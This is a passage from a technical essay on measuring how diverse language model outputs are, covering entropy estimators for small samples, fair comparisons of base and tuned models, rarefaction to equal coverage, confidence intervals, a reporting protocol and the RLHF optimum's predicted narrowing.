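We can't tell from the sample which estimate is right. If the model has only the nine states that appeared, its effective count can't exceed 9, so 9.7 is too high. If it also has many rare states that the sample missed, even 9.7 may be too low.

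Relying on states that appeared once is also risky because sorting errors create them. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that a sorting rule based on shared words leaves paraphrases in separate states. This inflates f₁, so the paper treats the resulting missing mass as an upper bound. Suppose two of the six states with one response are the same idea in different words. The table shows how merging them affects each estimate. The last row is an estimate of a different Hill number, based on how often pairs of responses match.

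| Estimate | Effective count | Effective count after the merger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 6.2 | 5.7 | −7% |
| Miller–Madow | 7.5 | 6.8 | −9% |
| Chao–Shen | 9.7 | 8.1 | −17% |
| Repeated pairs (order 2) | 5.4 | 5.3 | −3% |

Chao–Shen also varies widely from sample to sample when nearly every response is different. With 100 equally likely states, a sample of 20 often contains one, two or three states that appear twice, while the rest appear once. Chao–Shen then gives counts of 191, 92 and 59, respectively. In the 13% of samples with no repeats, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) notes that the software library it used avoids this by replacing f₁ with f₁ − 1.

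Still, Chao–Shen is usually the better choice for a model with varied outputs. Bastos and Montalvão tested six estimators on four distributions with 1,000 states, using 1,000 simulated samples of each size. When there were fewer observations than states, Chao–Shen had much smaller errors than the plug-in estimate and Miller–Madow. Their own method, which estimates the contributions of unseen, rare and common states separately, did about as well as Chao–Shen.

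A poor correction can give a plausible result. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared corrections for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and can't be negative. Where the data were sparse, Miller–Madow gave impossible values, as low as −3.17 bits. In the sparsest cases, Chao–Shen and similar corrections gave results that looked reasonable but were no more trustworthy. They stayed within 0.07 bits of the highest possible value, as did the uncorrected estimate.

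### Repeated pairs

Another approach avoids estimating unseen states. It takes every pair of responses in the sample and finds the share that fall into the same state:

Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

For the worked sample, this is (8 × 7 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(20 × 19) = 70/380 = 0.184. It is an unbiased estimate of Σ pᵢ², the probability that two responses match, for any distribution and any sample of two or more responses. The plug-in estimate, Σ p̂ᵢ², is 0.225, which is too high because it also compares each response with itself.

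The inverse, 1/0.184 = 5.4, estimates the Hill number of order 2. Merging the two states changed it by only 3%, because rare states hardly affect it. A state with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to Σ pᵢ² but 0.046 nats to the entropy.

This makes the estimate steadier, but the order-2 number reflects how often a user who asks twice will get the same kind of answer, and depends little on how many rare alternatives the model has. It can't be compared directly with published figures for exp(H), because it is never higher than exp(H) and is often much lower.

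The effective count estimated from matching pairs can also be unstable for some models. If a model has 100 equally likely states, 20 responses form 190 pairs, of which 1.9 are expected to match, with a standard deviation of 1.4. One match gives an effective count of 190, three give 63, and none gives infinity. A researcher with many comparable prompts can avoid infinite counts by averaging the match probabilities before inverting. The result reflects the average chance of a match, not the average of the prompts' effective counts.

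### From a corrected entropy to a corrected count

Inverting an unbiased estimate or taking its exponential introduces a bias. The exponential curve bends upwards, so an entropy estimate that is 0.5 nats too high raises the count by more than one that is 0.5 nats too low reduces it. If the entropy estimate is unbiased and its errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average count is too high by a factor of e^(σ²/2). On average, the count is then about 5% too high when σ = 0.3 and 20% too high when σ = 0.6.

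Plug-in entropy is too low on average, but taking the exponential of a noisy entropy estimate makes the effective state count too high, so the two biases partly cancel in an uncorrected count. Correcting the entropy removes only the first bias, and a noisy correction makes the second larger. Averaging the entropies over prompts before taking the exponential reduces the second bias, because the average is less noisy. This gives the geometric mean of the counts instead of the ordinary mean, so a study should state which one it reports.

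### Estimators for about ten responses

Several recent estimators are designed for the small samples common in language model research. Most papers on these estimators use semantic entropy to detect wrong answers, but the estimators also apply to diversity studies.

McCabe and colleagues first estimate the total number of states, which they call the semantic alphabet size. They expect ten responses to miss at least one state if a model has more than four, assuming that the second most common state is half as likely as the first, the third is one-third as likely, and so on.

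McCabe and colleagues combine two estimates of the number of states. The first is the number of observed states divided by the Good–Turing coverage, which gives 9/0.70 = 12.9 for the worked sample. The second uses an NLI model's entailment scores for every pair of responses. The scores form a network, and the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network give a rough count of its clusters. The hybrid estimate is the larger of the two, or the network estimate alone if every response is in its own state. They then use the ratio of observed to estimated states in the Chao–Shen formula in place of the coverage.

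Dividing the number of observed states by their coverage assumes that the share of states observed equals the share of probability they cover. This is true when all states are equally likely. If the missing states are rarer than the observed ones, the estimate of the total number of states is too low.

McCabe and colleagues tested the hybrid method on five instruction-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They estimated entropy from ten responses and compared it with a reference value calculated from 100 responses and the models' token probabilities. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error for all 20 combinations of model and question set. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the error ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 for plug-in entropy, 0.96 to 1.31 for Chao–Shen, and 0.69 to 0.83 for the hybrid.

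The remaining errors are large. The square roots of the hybrid's BioASQ errors are between 0.83 and 0.91 nats, which correspond to a factor of 2.3 to 2.5 in the effective count. McCabe and colleagues treat the reference value as the true entropy because extra responses added little information well before the hundredth. But the reference is itself a form of plug-in estimate from 100 responses, which can miss rare states, so it is probably slightly too low. An estimator that corrected the bias completely would therefore appear to overestimate the entropy slightly in this test.

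The hybrid can also be far too high when a very rare state appears early. This happened on three questions for Gemma-3-12B. The reference entropy for each was below 0.05 nats, but both of the model's known states appeared in the first ten responses. If ten responses split nine to one, the plug-in entropy is 0.33 nats and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.53, more than ten times the reference. Studies of collapsed models will probably have some errors of this kind.

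**SENECA.** McCabe and Huang replace the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass with one that is consistent with itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Guess a missing mass m and multiply the observed shares by 1 − m.
2. Divide m equally among an estimated number of unseen states.
3. Calculate the average missing mass that samples of size n from this distribution would have.
4. Adjust m until the result of step 3 equals the guess.
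5. Put 1 − m into the Chao–Shen formula as the coverage.

One simple estimator McCabe and Huang tested for the number of unseen states is f₁(f₁ − 1)/[2(f₂ + 1)], where f₂ is the number of states that appear exactly twice. In the worked sample, this gives 6 × 5/(2 × 2) = 7.5. The method then converges to m = 0.25, compared with 0.30 from Good–Turing, and the effective count is 9.8. SENECA and Chao–Shen nearly agree on this sample because both raise the estimate mainly by giving rare states extra weight.

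McCabe and Huang simulated samples of ten from 72 distributions, with 1,000 trials for each. The distributions came from eight families and had between 2 and 50 states. The table gives root-mean-squared errors in nats for three of the families. In the Zipf families, a state's probability falls with its rank, faster in Zipf-1.5 than in Zipf-1. Chao–Wang–Jost is a later relative of Chao–Shen that also uses f₂.

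| Distribution | Number of states | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Chao–Wang–Jost | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2–10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniform | 20–50 | 1.39 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Zipf-1 | 2–10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Zipf-1 | 20–50 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Zipf-1.5 | 2–10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Zipf-1.5 | 20–50 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

SENECA had the smallest average error in all eight families when there were more states than responses. Its advantage was large for even distributions but almost disappeared for Zipf-1.5, the most uneven of the three. The output distribution of a tuned model with one dominant state is more like Zipf-1.5, so the results for even distributions probably overstate SENECA's benefit for studies of mode collapse. When there were no more states than responses, the James–Stein estimator was often slightly better.

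SENECA also did best overall on 58 collections of tropical insects. McCabe and Huang treated each collection as a complete population and drew samples of 10 to 50 from it, so the true entropy was known. They then tested how well the estimators detected wrong answers by five language models on six question sets. Chao–Shen, SENECA and three other corrections all beat plug-in entropy, but their overall scores differed by less than 0.001 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that only estimates the number of states did best. As McCabe and Huang acknowledge, this test measures how well a score ranks answers, so it is weak evidence about which estimator gives the most accurate entropy.

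SHADE, the soft-hybrid estimator in *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also combines an estimate based on coverage with one based on the entailment network. Its coverage formula uses f₂ as well as f₁, and gives 0.75 for the worked sample. When coverage is high, SHADE is a weighted average of the two estimates, with less weight on the network-based one as coverage rises. When coverage is low, it is slightly above the larger of the two.

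The researchers drew 100 responses to each question, counted the states, and then estimated that number from subsamples. The table gives the average error of these estimates, pooled over questions and models.

| Responses | Observed states only | McCabe and colleagues' hybrid | SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.52 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.06 | 3.01 |
| 25 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.14 |

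SHADE's advantage over the earlier hybrid is greatest at five responses and very small at ten. Doubling the sample from 25 to 50 responses reduced the error more than switching from the simplest method to SHADE at 25 did. The test evaluates estimates of the number of states, the Hill number that depends most on rare states, so it doesn't show how accurate SHADE's entropy estimates are.

SHADE ends by adding a correction of (k − 1)/(2n), where k is the number of observed states and n is the number of responses. The formula comes from the bias of entropy in nats, but Pan and colleagues add it to a number of states. This mismatch probably matters little, because the correction adds only 0.2 states when there are five observed states and ten responses. In their test of detecting wrong answers, SHADE did best on average with five responses, but plug-in entropy did better with ten.

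None of these corrections helps when every response falls into one state. Miller–Madow adds (1 − 1)/(2n) = 0, Good–Turing coverage is 1, and McCabe and Huang prove that SENECA equals the plug-in estimate. All of them give an effective count of 1, although 20 identical responses are compatible with other states having 14% of the probability. For a nearly collapsed model, an upper limit on the probability of other states is more informative than a corrected count.

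### What no estimator can recover without assumptions

No entropy estimator that uses a fixed number of responses, n, can be unbiased for every distribution (Paninski 2003, cited by McCabe and Huang). An estimator's average is the sum, over all possible samples, of each sample's estimate times its probability. That probability is a product of n of the pᵢ, so the average is a polynomial in the pᵢ. Entropy contains logarithms and isn't a polynomial, so the two can't be equal for every distribution.

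Grassberger (2021), in *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators*, claims that a new class of estimators is unbiased for a special choice of parameters, and notes that this is widely thought impossible. By the polynomial argument, however, no single choice of parameters can work for every distribution at a fixed sample size, so the parameters would have to depend on the unknown probabilities, which a researcher can only estimate.

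A more serious problem is that a small sample may contain no information about how the unseen probability is divided. Two models could behave identically 95% of the time but differ in the other 5%, where the first always gives the same rare response and the second chooses evenly among a million. The second has 0.05 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.69 nats more entropy, and therefore twice the effective count. In 74% of samples of 20 responses, at most one response is rare, so the sample can't distinguish the two models. Any estimator that is right about one of them must then be wrong about the other. Since the second model could have any number of rare responses, the data alone can't set an upper limit on its entropy.

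Extrapolation is safe only over a short distance. Good and George Toulmin's formula predicts how many new states would appear in t × n additional responses:

new states ≈ t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

For the worked sample, f₁ = 6 and f₂ = f₄ = f₈ = 1. Another 20 responses should reveal 6 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 3 new states. For another 40 responses, t = 2 and the formula gives 12 − 4 − 16 − 256 = −264, an impossible count. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* describes the formula as unbiased and reliable up to a doubling of the sample, but potentially unstable beyond that.

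Every estimate that goes further makes an assumption about the unseen states. Bastos and Montalvão assume these states are all equally likely, because there is no other information about them. The more complex methods McCabe and Huang tried for estimating the number of states assume every state has at least some minimum probability. For ten responses that include at least one state seen only once, SENECA's default minimum is 1/35, or about 3%. The tuned model in the earlier example has four states with probabilities below that.

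Some assumptions are easy to justify. A survey question with five options has at most five states, apart from invalid answers, so its entropy can't exceed ln 5 by much. An open request for a story has no such limit, and a corrected count of its states depends partly on which assumption the researcher chooses. To compare two models, a researcher can restrict both to the same estimated coverage instead of estimating how many states went unseen.

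## How should a base model and a tuned model be compared?

A comparison of a base model with its tuned version should isolate the effect of tuning. This is difficult because the two models need different prompts, write at different lengths and fail in different ways. Sampling settings, prompt format and sample size can also create or hide a difference in diversity.

### Temperature and top-p

The same temperature and top-p can affect the two models unequally, though using the same settings for both is a sensible precaution. In the earlier example, the base model has eight states and the tuned model has six. If each answer is a single token, a top-p of 0.9 leaves the base model with six states and lowers its effective state count from 6.5 to 5.2. The tuned model's dominant state has a probability of 0.90, so top-p removes all the others and the count falls from 1.6 to 1. The measured loss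 of diversity therefore rises from 76% to 81%.

Sampling at temperature 1 without top-p avoids this problem, because the responses then come from the model's own distribution. Using each model's recommended settings instead measures the variety that users get. Karouzos and colleagues found that their base model was less diverse at the matched settings than at its recommended ones, by 11% on an embedding measure, 18% on a measure of distinct word sequences and 3% on an NLI measure. The embedding measure fell by 62% between the base model and the Think SFT model, so the matched settings can't explain the loss and, if anything, made it look slightly smaller.

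A result at one temperature may not hold at another. Every alignment method in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) gave more varied responses at temperature 1.0 than at 0.1, and the branching factors of Llama-3-70B and its tuned version nearly converged at 0.6. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) plot accuracy against diversity over a range of temperatures. They use 25 responses per problem and count only the correct ones towards diversity. If a tuned model is less diverse than its base model at every level of accuracy, the result doesn't depend on one choice of temperature.

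### Responses that are not answers

Higher temperatures produce more invalid answers, and base models tend to give more of these to begin with. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, separate the two effects in a study of 14 language models. Despite the title, it concerns how to choose each token and not how many responses to draw. Validity is the total probability of valid responses, and diversity is

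exp(H over valid responses) / number of valid responses

which equals 1 when the model chooses evenly among all of them.

They asked models for short strings of random digits or for a random US state, because every valid answer to these requests is known in advance, and calculated the probability of each valid answer at many temperatures. Raising the temperature spread the probability more evenly over the valid answers, but invalid answers gained a large share well before the valid ones became equally likely. The trade-off was worse for longer strings.

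Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that these losses multiply if token probabilities fall geometrically with rank and the valid tokens rank first. Suppose an answer has m points with at least two valid next tokens. If the probability of an invalid answer must be at most ε, diversity can't exceed e^(−m × c(ε)), where c(ε) approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero. In that limit, the model almost always takes the top token at each point, so it uses at most half of the options there and at most (1/2)^m of all valid answers. With ten such points, that is about 0.1%. Real distributions are only roughly geometric, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the trade-off than for estimating its size.

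They also tested open-ended requests such as stories and jokes. For each sampling method, they searched a grid of settings for the one that gave the highest diversity while keeping validity at 0.8 or above. Diversity, measured as average embedding distance, was 0.25 with no filter or with top-p, 0.29 with min-p (which drops tokens far less likely than the top one) and 0.33 with top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens). An idealized filter that drew the first two tokens only from those a judge had marked as valid reached 0.40. The margins around these figures were 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking is uncertain, but a researcher can use the same design to compare base and tuned models at equal validity instead of equal temperature.

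Lowering the temperature narrows a model's answers and raising it makes more of them invalid, so no setting is neutral. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, used 0.9 as a compromise and reports that its broader conclusions held at other settings.

How malformed responses are handled can matter more than the temperature. Suppose a base model gives 20 responses, of which 12 divide evenly among four states and 8 are unrelated fragments. The tuned model's 20 responses all divide evenly among the same four states, so its effective state count is 4.

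| Treatment of the 8 fragments | Base model's effective count | Apparent loss from tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4.0 | 0% |
| Put them in one state | 4.5 | 11% |
| Give each its own state | 10.3 | 61% |

Leaving out malformed responses is usually best for measuring variety among answers, as long as the study reports how many it left out. But the base model then has 12 usable responses and the tuned model has 20, so the researcher should keep sampling the base model until it has enough valid responses. Only failures to answer should count as malformed, not wrong or badly written answers.

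### Chat template or plain text

Developers train a chat model on conversations in a fixed format, with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. People normally use the model with this chat template, but a base model has not learned to answer in it. If the base model continues plain text and the tuned model receives its template, the comparison changes both the training and the prompt format.

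Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template by comparing three conditions: the base model with a plain-text prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. They tested five pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 53 story prompts. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. Even without the template, the tuned model was less diverse than the base model in all five pairs, on every measure they calculated separately for each prompt, so the template did not account for the whole gap. Adding the template typically reduced diversity further.

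Each prompt included the first 20 tokens of a human story to keep the base models on task, with a different opening for each of the 50 responses. These openings would add some variety even if a model always continued in the same way, so the measured percentage loss in diversity is probably smaller than it would be with identical prompts.

The template alone can have a large effect on diversity. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Six of their nine tasks used 512 prompts with ten responses each, and the score was the average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt. The table shows completing a short story, which had the largest differences, and writing a sentence that contains given words, which had the smallest.

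| Model | Story, template | Story, plain | Sentence, template | Sentence, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Plain prompts gave higher diversity than the chat template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Raising the temperature increased diversity in both formats, but by much less with the template. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only slightly. A plain-text dialogue with the words "user" and "assistant" gave more diversity than the full template, but much less than the plain prompt.

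For the other three tasks, Yun and colleagues measured the entropy of the topics, destinations or book titles in 1,024 responses. They define this entropy as normalized, which would cap it at 1, but they report values as high as 4.8. Readers therefore can't safely convert these figures into effective counts.

Removing the chat template also means testing a model in a format it wasn't trained on. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same examples, once in chat format and once in plain text. On short-story completion, the chat-format model scored 0.36 for diversity with its template and 0.47 without it, while the model trained and tested on plain text scored 0.40. Much of the extra variety on this task may therefore come from the mismatch between training and testing formats. On longer writing prompts, the scores were 0.42, 0.55 and 0.53 in the same order, so the plain format itself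 seems to increase variety there.

The mismatch also lowers accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the chat-format model solved 39% with its template and 24% without it, and the plain-text model solved 44%. Some of the variety that appears when a researcher drops the template probably comes from worse answers.

Choosing a prompt for the base model is just as difficult. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) leaves base models out of its comparison of training stages because they would have needed special prompts to give coherent answers, and those prompts would have distorted the comparison. The paper tests base models separately on writing metaphors, using plain completion, worked examples and an imitation of an assistant. Some of these prompts made the base models converge much as tuned models do. A base model's diversity therefore depends on the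 prompt. A vague prompt that invites digressions makes the loss from tuning look larger, and worked examples that steer every answer the same way make it look smaller.

### Response length

A longer response has more room for distinct words and claims, so a model can score higher on some diversity measures just by writing more. Measures that divide by length can instead favor shorter responses. If two stories differ only in their endings, a length limit that cuts both off before then puts them in the same state.

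Karouzos and colleagues found that answer length did not predict diversity across their 15 tasks. Answers to school mathematics problems and to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both averaged about 140 words, but their embedding diversity was 0.128 and 0.262 respectively. These figures are averages over 13 models, so they don't rule out that length affects diversity when two models answer the same prompt.

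Measures that count words or claims depend on sample size, so a common remedy is to reduce every sample to the same amount of text. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) computes word entropy on random draws of 703 tokens, the smallest total in its data. This greatly weakened the dependence on sample size but did not remove it, and what remained changed with the number of tokens drawn.

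### Equal samples and equal coverage

Drawing the same number of responses from each model favours the less diverse one, because a small sample misses more of a varied model's states. In an extreme case, the varied model's state count reaches the maximum that the sample allows. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten responses to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-14B and its base model and grouped them by shared word pairs. The base model averaged 9.26 groups out of a possible 10, compared with 3.58 for the tuned model. Because the base model's average was already close to the limit, the ratio of 2.6 would probably be higher in a larger sample.

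Rarefaction to equal coverage compares the models at sample sizes where the states seen so far account for the same share of each model's probability. Suppose a tuned model has 10 equally likely states and its base model has 40, so the true ratio of their effective counts is 4. The table shows average results for different sample sizes, with effective counts calculated from the average plug-in entropy.

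| Sample | Coverage | Estimated effective count |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 20 responses | 0.40 | 14.8 |
| Tuned model, 20 responses | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| Tuned model, 5 responses | 0.41 | 3.9 |

With 20 responses from each model, the base model appears only 1.9 times as diverse as the tuned model. Cutting the tuned model's sample to 5 responses makes the two samples' coverage nearly equal and raises the ratio to 3.8.

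This works almost exactly here because all states are equally likely, so samples with equal coverage contain the same share of each model's states. For other distributions, the ratio can change with the level of coverage, and the comparison still leaves out differences among states that neither sample reached.

In practice, the researcher estimates each model's coverage, takes the lowest value as the target, and draws random subsamples from the other models that are small enough to match it. The diversity of each model is the average over its subsamples. Wright and colleagues estimate coverage with a formula by Anne Chao and Lou Jost:

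coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

where n is the sample size and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of states that appear once and twice. The fraction on the right is a small adjustment to the Good–Turing estimate. For the earlier sample of 20 responses with six states seen once and one seen twice, it changes the coverage only from 0.70 to 0.705.

Coverage estimates from 20 responses are very noisy, and a sample cut to five is too small to measure much. Drawing more responses from the more varied model works better. In the example, the base model needs about 83 responses to reach the coverage that the tuned model reaches with 20. Sorting errors can also make the match inaccurate. If the sorting rule wrongly splits the base model's rambling responses into separate states, the base model's coverage will look too low, the researcher will cut the tuned model's sample too far, and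 the loss from tuning will look too large.

### The variety of claims in 27 systems

Wright and colleagues used this method to measure what they call epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a system's answers. They tested 27 systems from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. All were tuned, so the study compares assistants with one another, not with their base models.

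The 155 topics included general ones, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and people and events from 12 countries. For each topic, every system answered the same 200 requests, such as a request for an essay, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Each system did this once without search results and once with passages from web search results in the prompt, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This produced 1.7 million responses. The baseline was the text of up to 40 pages from a Google search for the topic. Responses were limited to 2,100 tokens, roughly the median length of those pages.

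The researchers then turned the text into counts:

1. Llama 3.1 70B split the responses into 70 million single claims, three sentences at a time.
2. An NLI model compared each claim with the six most similar earlier ones and merged those that entailed each other. In a trial with ten candidates, 98.4% of matches were among the first six.
3. A clustering algorithm broke up any group of more than 100 claims.
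4. For each topic, the researchers reduced the samples to the lowest coverage of any system and calculated exp(H).

A language-model judge, which the researchers had checked against human ratings, rated the groups' cohesion 4.17 out of 5. It also found that about 14% of the ungrouped claims it checked belonged in an existing group. Leaving such claims ungrouped inflates the counts, perhaps more for some systems than for others.

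Diversity rose across releases in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps at Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had more than five times the effective count of GPT-4o. No system reached the search baseline, but GPT-5 came closest, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic compared with 3,110 for search. The true gap is probably larger, because the search text was a less complete sample, with much lower coverage than the systems' answers, and Wright and colleagues did not reduce the systems' samples to match it.

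Models averaged 940 effective claims without retrieval, and RAG added about 657. Small models had about 219 more than medium-sized ones, and large models had 186 fewer. When Wright and colleagues measured the same responses by average embedding similarity, the effects of RAG and model size disappeared, and so did most of the rise over time. Embeddings can place contradictory claims close together, so this measure could easily miss such differences.

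The rise is good evidence that not every new generation of assistants is narrower than the last. But it doesn't show that tuning reduces diversity less than it used to, because newer systems also differ in their base models and training data. The count also includes false claims, so a system could raise its count by making more varied mistakes.

### Averaging over prompts

Two common ways to average effective counts can give very different results. If one prompt has a count of 1 and another has a count of 16, the ordinary mean is 8.5. Averaging the entropies first gives (0 + 2.77)/2 = 1.39 nats, which converts back to a count of e^1.39 ≈ 4, the geometric mean of the two counts.

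The choice between an ordinary and a geometric mean can reverse the result. If tuning changes the effective state counts on two prompts from 1 and 16 to 2 and 12, the ordinary mean falls from 8.5 to 7, but the geometric mean rises from 4 to 4.9. The ordinary mean gives most of the weight to open-ended prompts. The geometric mean gives a doubling the same weight on every prompt, so it is usually better for measuring proportional losses. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) likewise reports the exponential of an entropy conditional on the prompt, though it calculates that entropy from similarities instead of states.

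Pooling all the responses before calculating the entropy measures something different. If X is the prompt and S is the state, the chain rule gives

H(S) = H(S given X) + I(X; S)

H(S given X) is the average per-prompt entropy, with each prompt weighted by its share of the responses. I(X; S) is the mutual information between the prompt and the state.

Pooling outputs across prompts can completely hide a collapse within prompts. Suppose a base model chooses evenly among the same four states on each of four prompts, and the tuned model always gives a single state for each prompt, with a different state for each one. The pooled effective count stays at 4, while the per-prompt count falls from 4 to 1. The pooled count doesn't change because the mutual information between prompt and state rises from 0 to ln 4, which exactly offsets the loss of per-prompt entropy.

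Wright and colleagues count the different claims in the pooled answers to 200 differently worded requests on each topic. A system could therefore score well by making different claims in an essay and a speech, even if it always answered the same request the same way. Pooling suits their question because they are studying the information that many people would see collectively.

### Confidence intervals

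The main source of random error is usually the choice of prompts, because tuning may narrow answers to one prompt and not to another. If the true change in entropy has variance σ² across N prompts, and n responses per prompt add sampling noise with variance τ²/n, the standard error of the average change is

√[(σ² + τ²/n) / N]

Suppose σ is 0.6 nats, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats with 20 responses per prompt, and the budget is 2,000 responses per model. The last column gives the approximate entropy bias for a model with eight states.

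| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.07 | −0.18 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

The tuned model's bias usually offsets only part of the base model's bias. For these models, 50 prompts with 40 responses each would be a reasonable compromise between random error and bias.

A bootstrap estimates the random error by repeatedly resampling the data. The researcher draws N prompts at random with replacement, takes both models' results for each one, and recalculates the average difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form a 95% confidence interval. Wright and colleagues resampled their 155 topics this way.

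Resampling single responses within a fixed set of prompts would make the interval too narrow, because it ignores the variation between prompts. With 100 prompts and 20 responses each, the standard error would be 0.03 instead of 0.07. If several prompts are versions of the same question, the researcher should resample them as a group.

Both models should answer the same prompts, because some prompts produce more varied answers than others with any model. Suppose each model's entropy has a standard deviation of 1 nat across prompts, and the two models' entropies have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.63 nats for matched prompts and 1.41 nats for separate sets, so an unpaired study would need five times as many prompts for the same precision. Peeperkorn and colleagues used a paired test on their 53 prompts, but it was one-tailed, so it could detect only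 a loss of diversity. A two-tailed test could also detect a gain.

The bootstrap doesn't remove the bias in plug-in entropy, because resampling prompts leaves the same bias in every average. Resampling responses makes the bias worse. If 20 responses fall into 20 different states, a resample of 20 contains only about 13 of those states on average, so practically every resampled entropy is below the original estimate.

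The interval also applies only to the two models tested. Another training run with the same method might reduce diversity by a different amount, and measuring that variation requires repeated runs.

### A reporting protocol

A study that compares a base model with its tuned version should:

1. Name both models and the training between them, and give the temperature, top-p and maximum length. Include results at temperature 1 without top-p and at one or more other settings.
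2. Publish the exact prompts, and test the tuned model both with the base model's plain-text prompt and with its own chat template.
3. Report each model's share of malformed responses, and the results with and without them.
4. Give the number of prompts, the number of valid responses per prompt and the estimated coverage. Show the effective counts at equal coverage next to the uncorrected ones.
5. Report the geometric mean of the per-prompt effective counts and the average dominant-mode share, with any pooled figure listed separately.
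6. Give a confidence interval for the paired difference that comes from resampling prompts, and name any correction for entropy bias.
7. Release the responses and their state labels so that other researchers can sort them under a different rule.

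## What does the training objective predict for these numbers?

For a single prompt, the standard RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, is

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where p is the model in training, p_ref is the reference model (normally the SFT model), r(y) is the reward for response y, and KL(p ‖ p_ref) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p_ref(y)]. The distribution that maximizes J has an exact formula, so we can calculate the entropy, effective state count and dominant-mode share that training would reach if it fully succeeded.

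### The optimum

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) gives a short derivation. Define

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[p*(y)/p_ref(y)] + β ln Z. When we put this into J, the p_ref terms cancel and leave

J(p) = β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the only maximum.

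Z also cancels when we compare two responses, i and j:

p*(i)/p*(j) = [p_ref(i)/p_ref(j)] × exp[(rᵢ − rⱼ)/β]

Suppose two states are equally likely in the reference model, all responses within a state have the same reward, and the two states' rewards differ by 0.2. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the predicted ratio of the states' probabilities after training is e⁴ = 54.6. The probabilities are then 0.982 and 0.018, with an entropy of 0.09 nats and an effective count of 1.09. Halving the reward gap to 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and an effective count of 1.44. At any β, states with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model.

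The reward r and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Readers can therefore predict little about the narrowing from a published β unless the study also reports the spread of its rewards.

If rewards vary within a state, the state's share after training is proportional to its reference probability times the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses in that state. The highest rewards dominate this average. Suppose all hiking suggestions score 0.5, while half of the museum suggestions score 0.7 and half score 0.3. Both states have the same average reward, but at β = 0.05 the average of exp(r/β) is 27 times as large for museums. If the reference model split its responses equally between the two, museum suggestions would make up 96% of responses after training.

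### What happens as β falls

In the next example, the reference model suggests hiking with probability 0.60, a museum with 0.30 and baking with 0.10. Each hiking suggestion has a reward of 0, and all others have a reward of 0.2.

| β | Hiking | Museum | Baking | Entropy | Effective state count | Dominant-mode share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.45 | 0.60 |
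| 1 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 2.56 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.01 | 2.75 | 0.48 |
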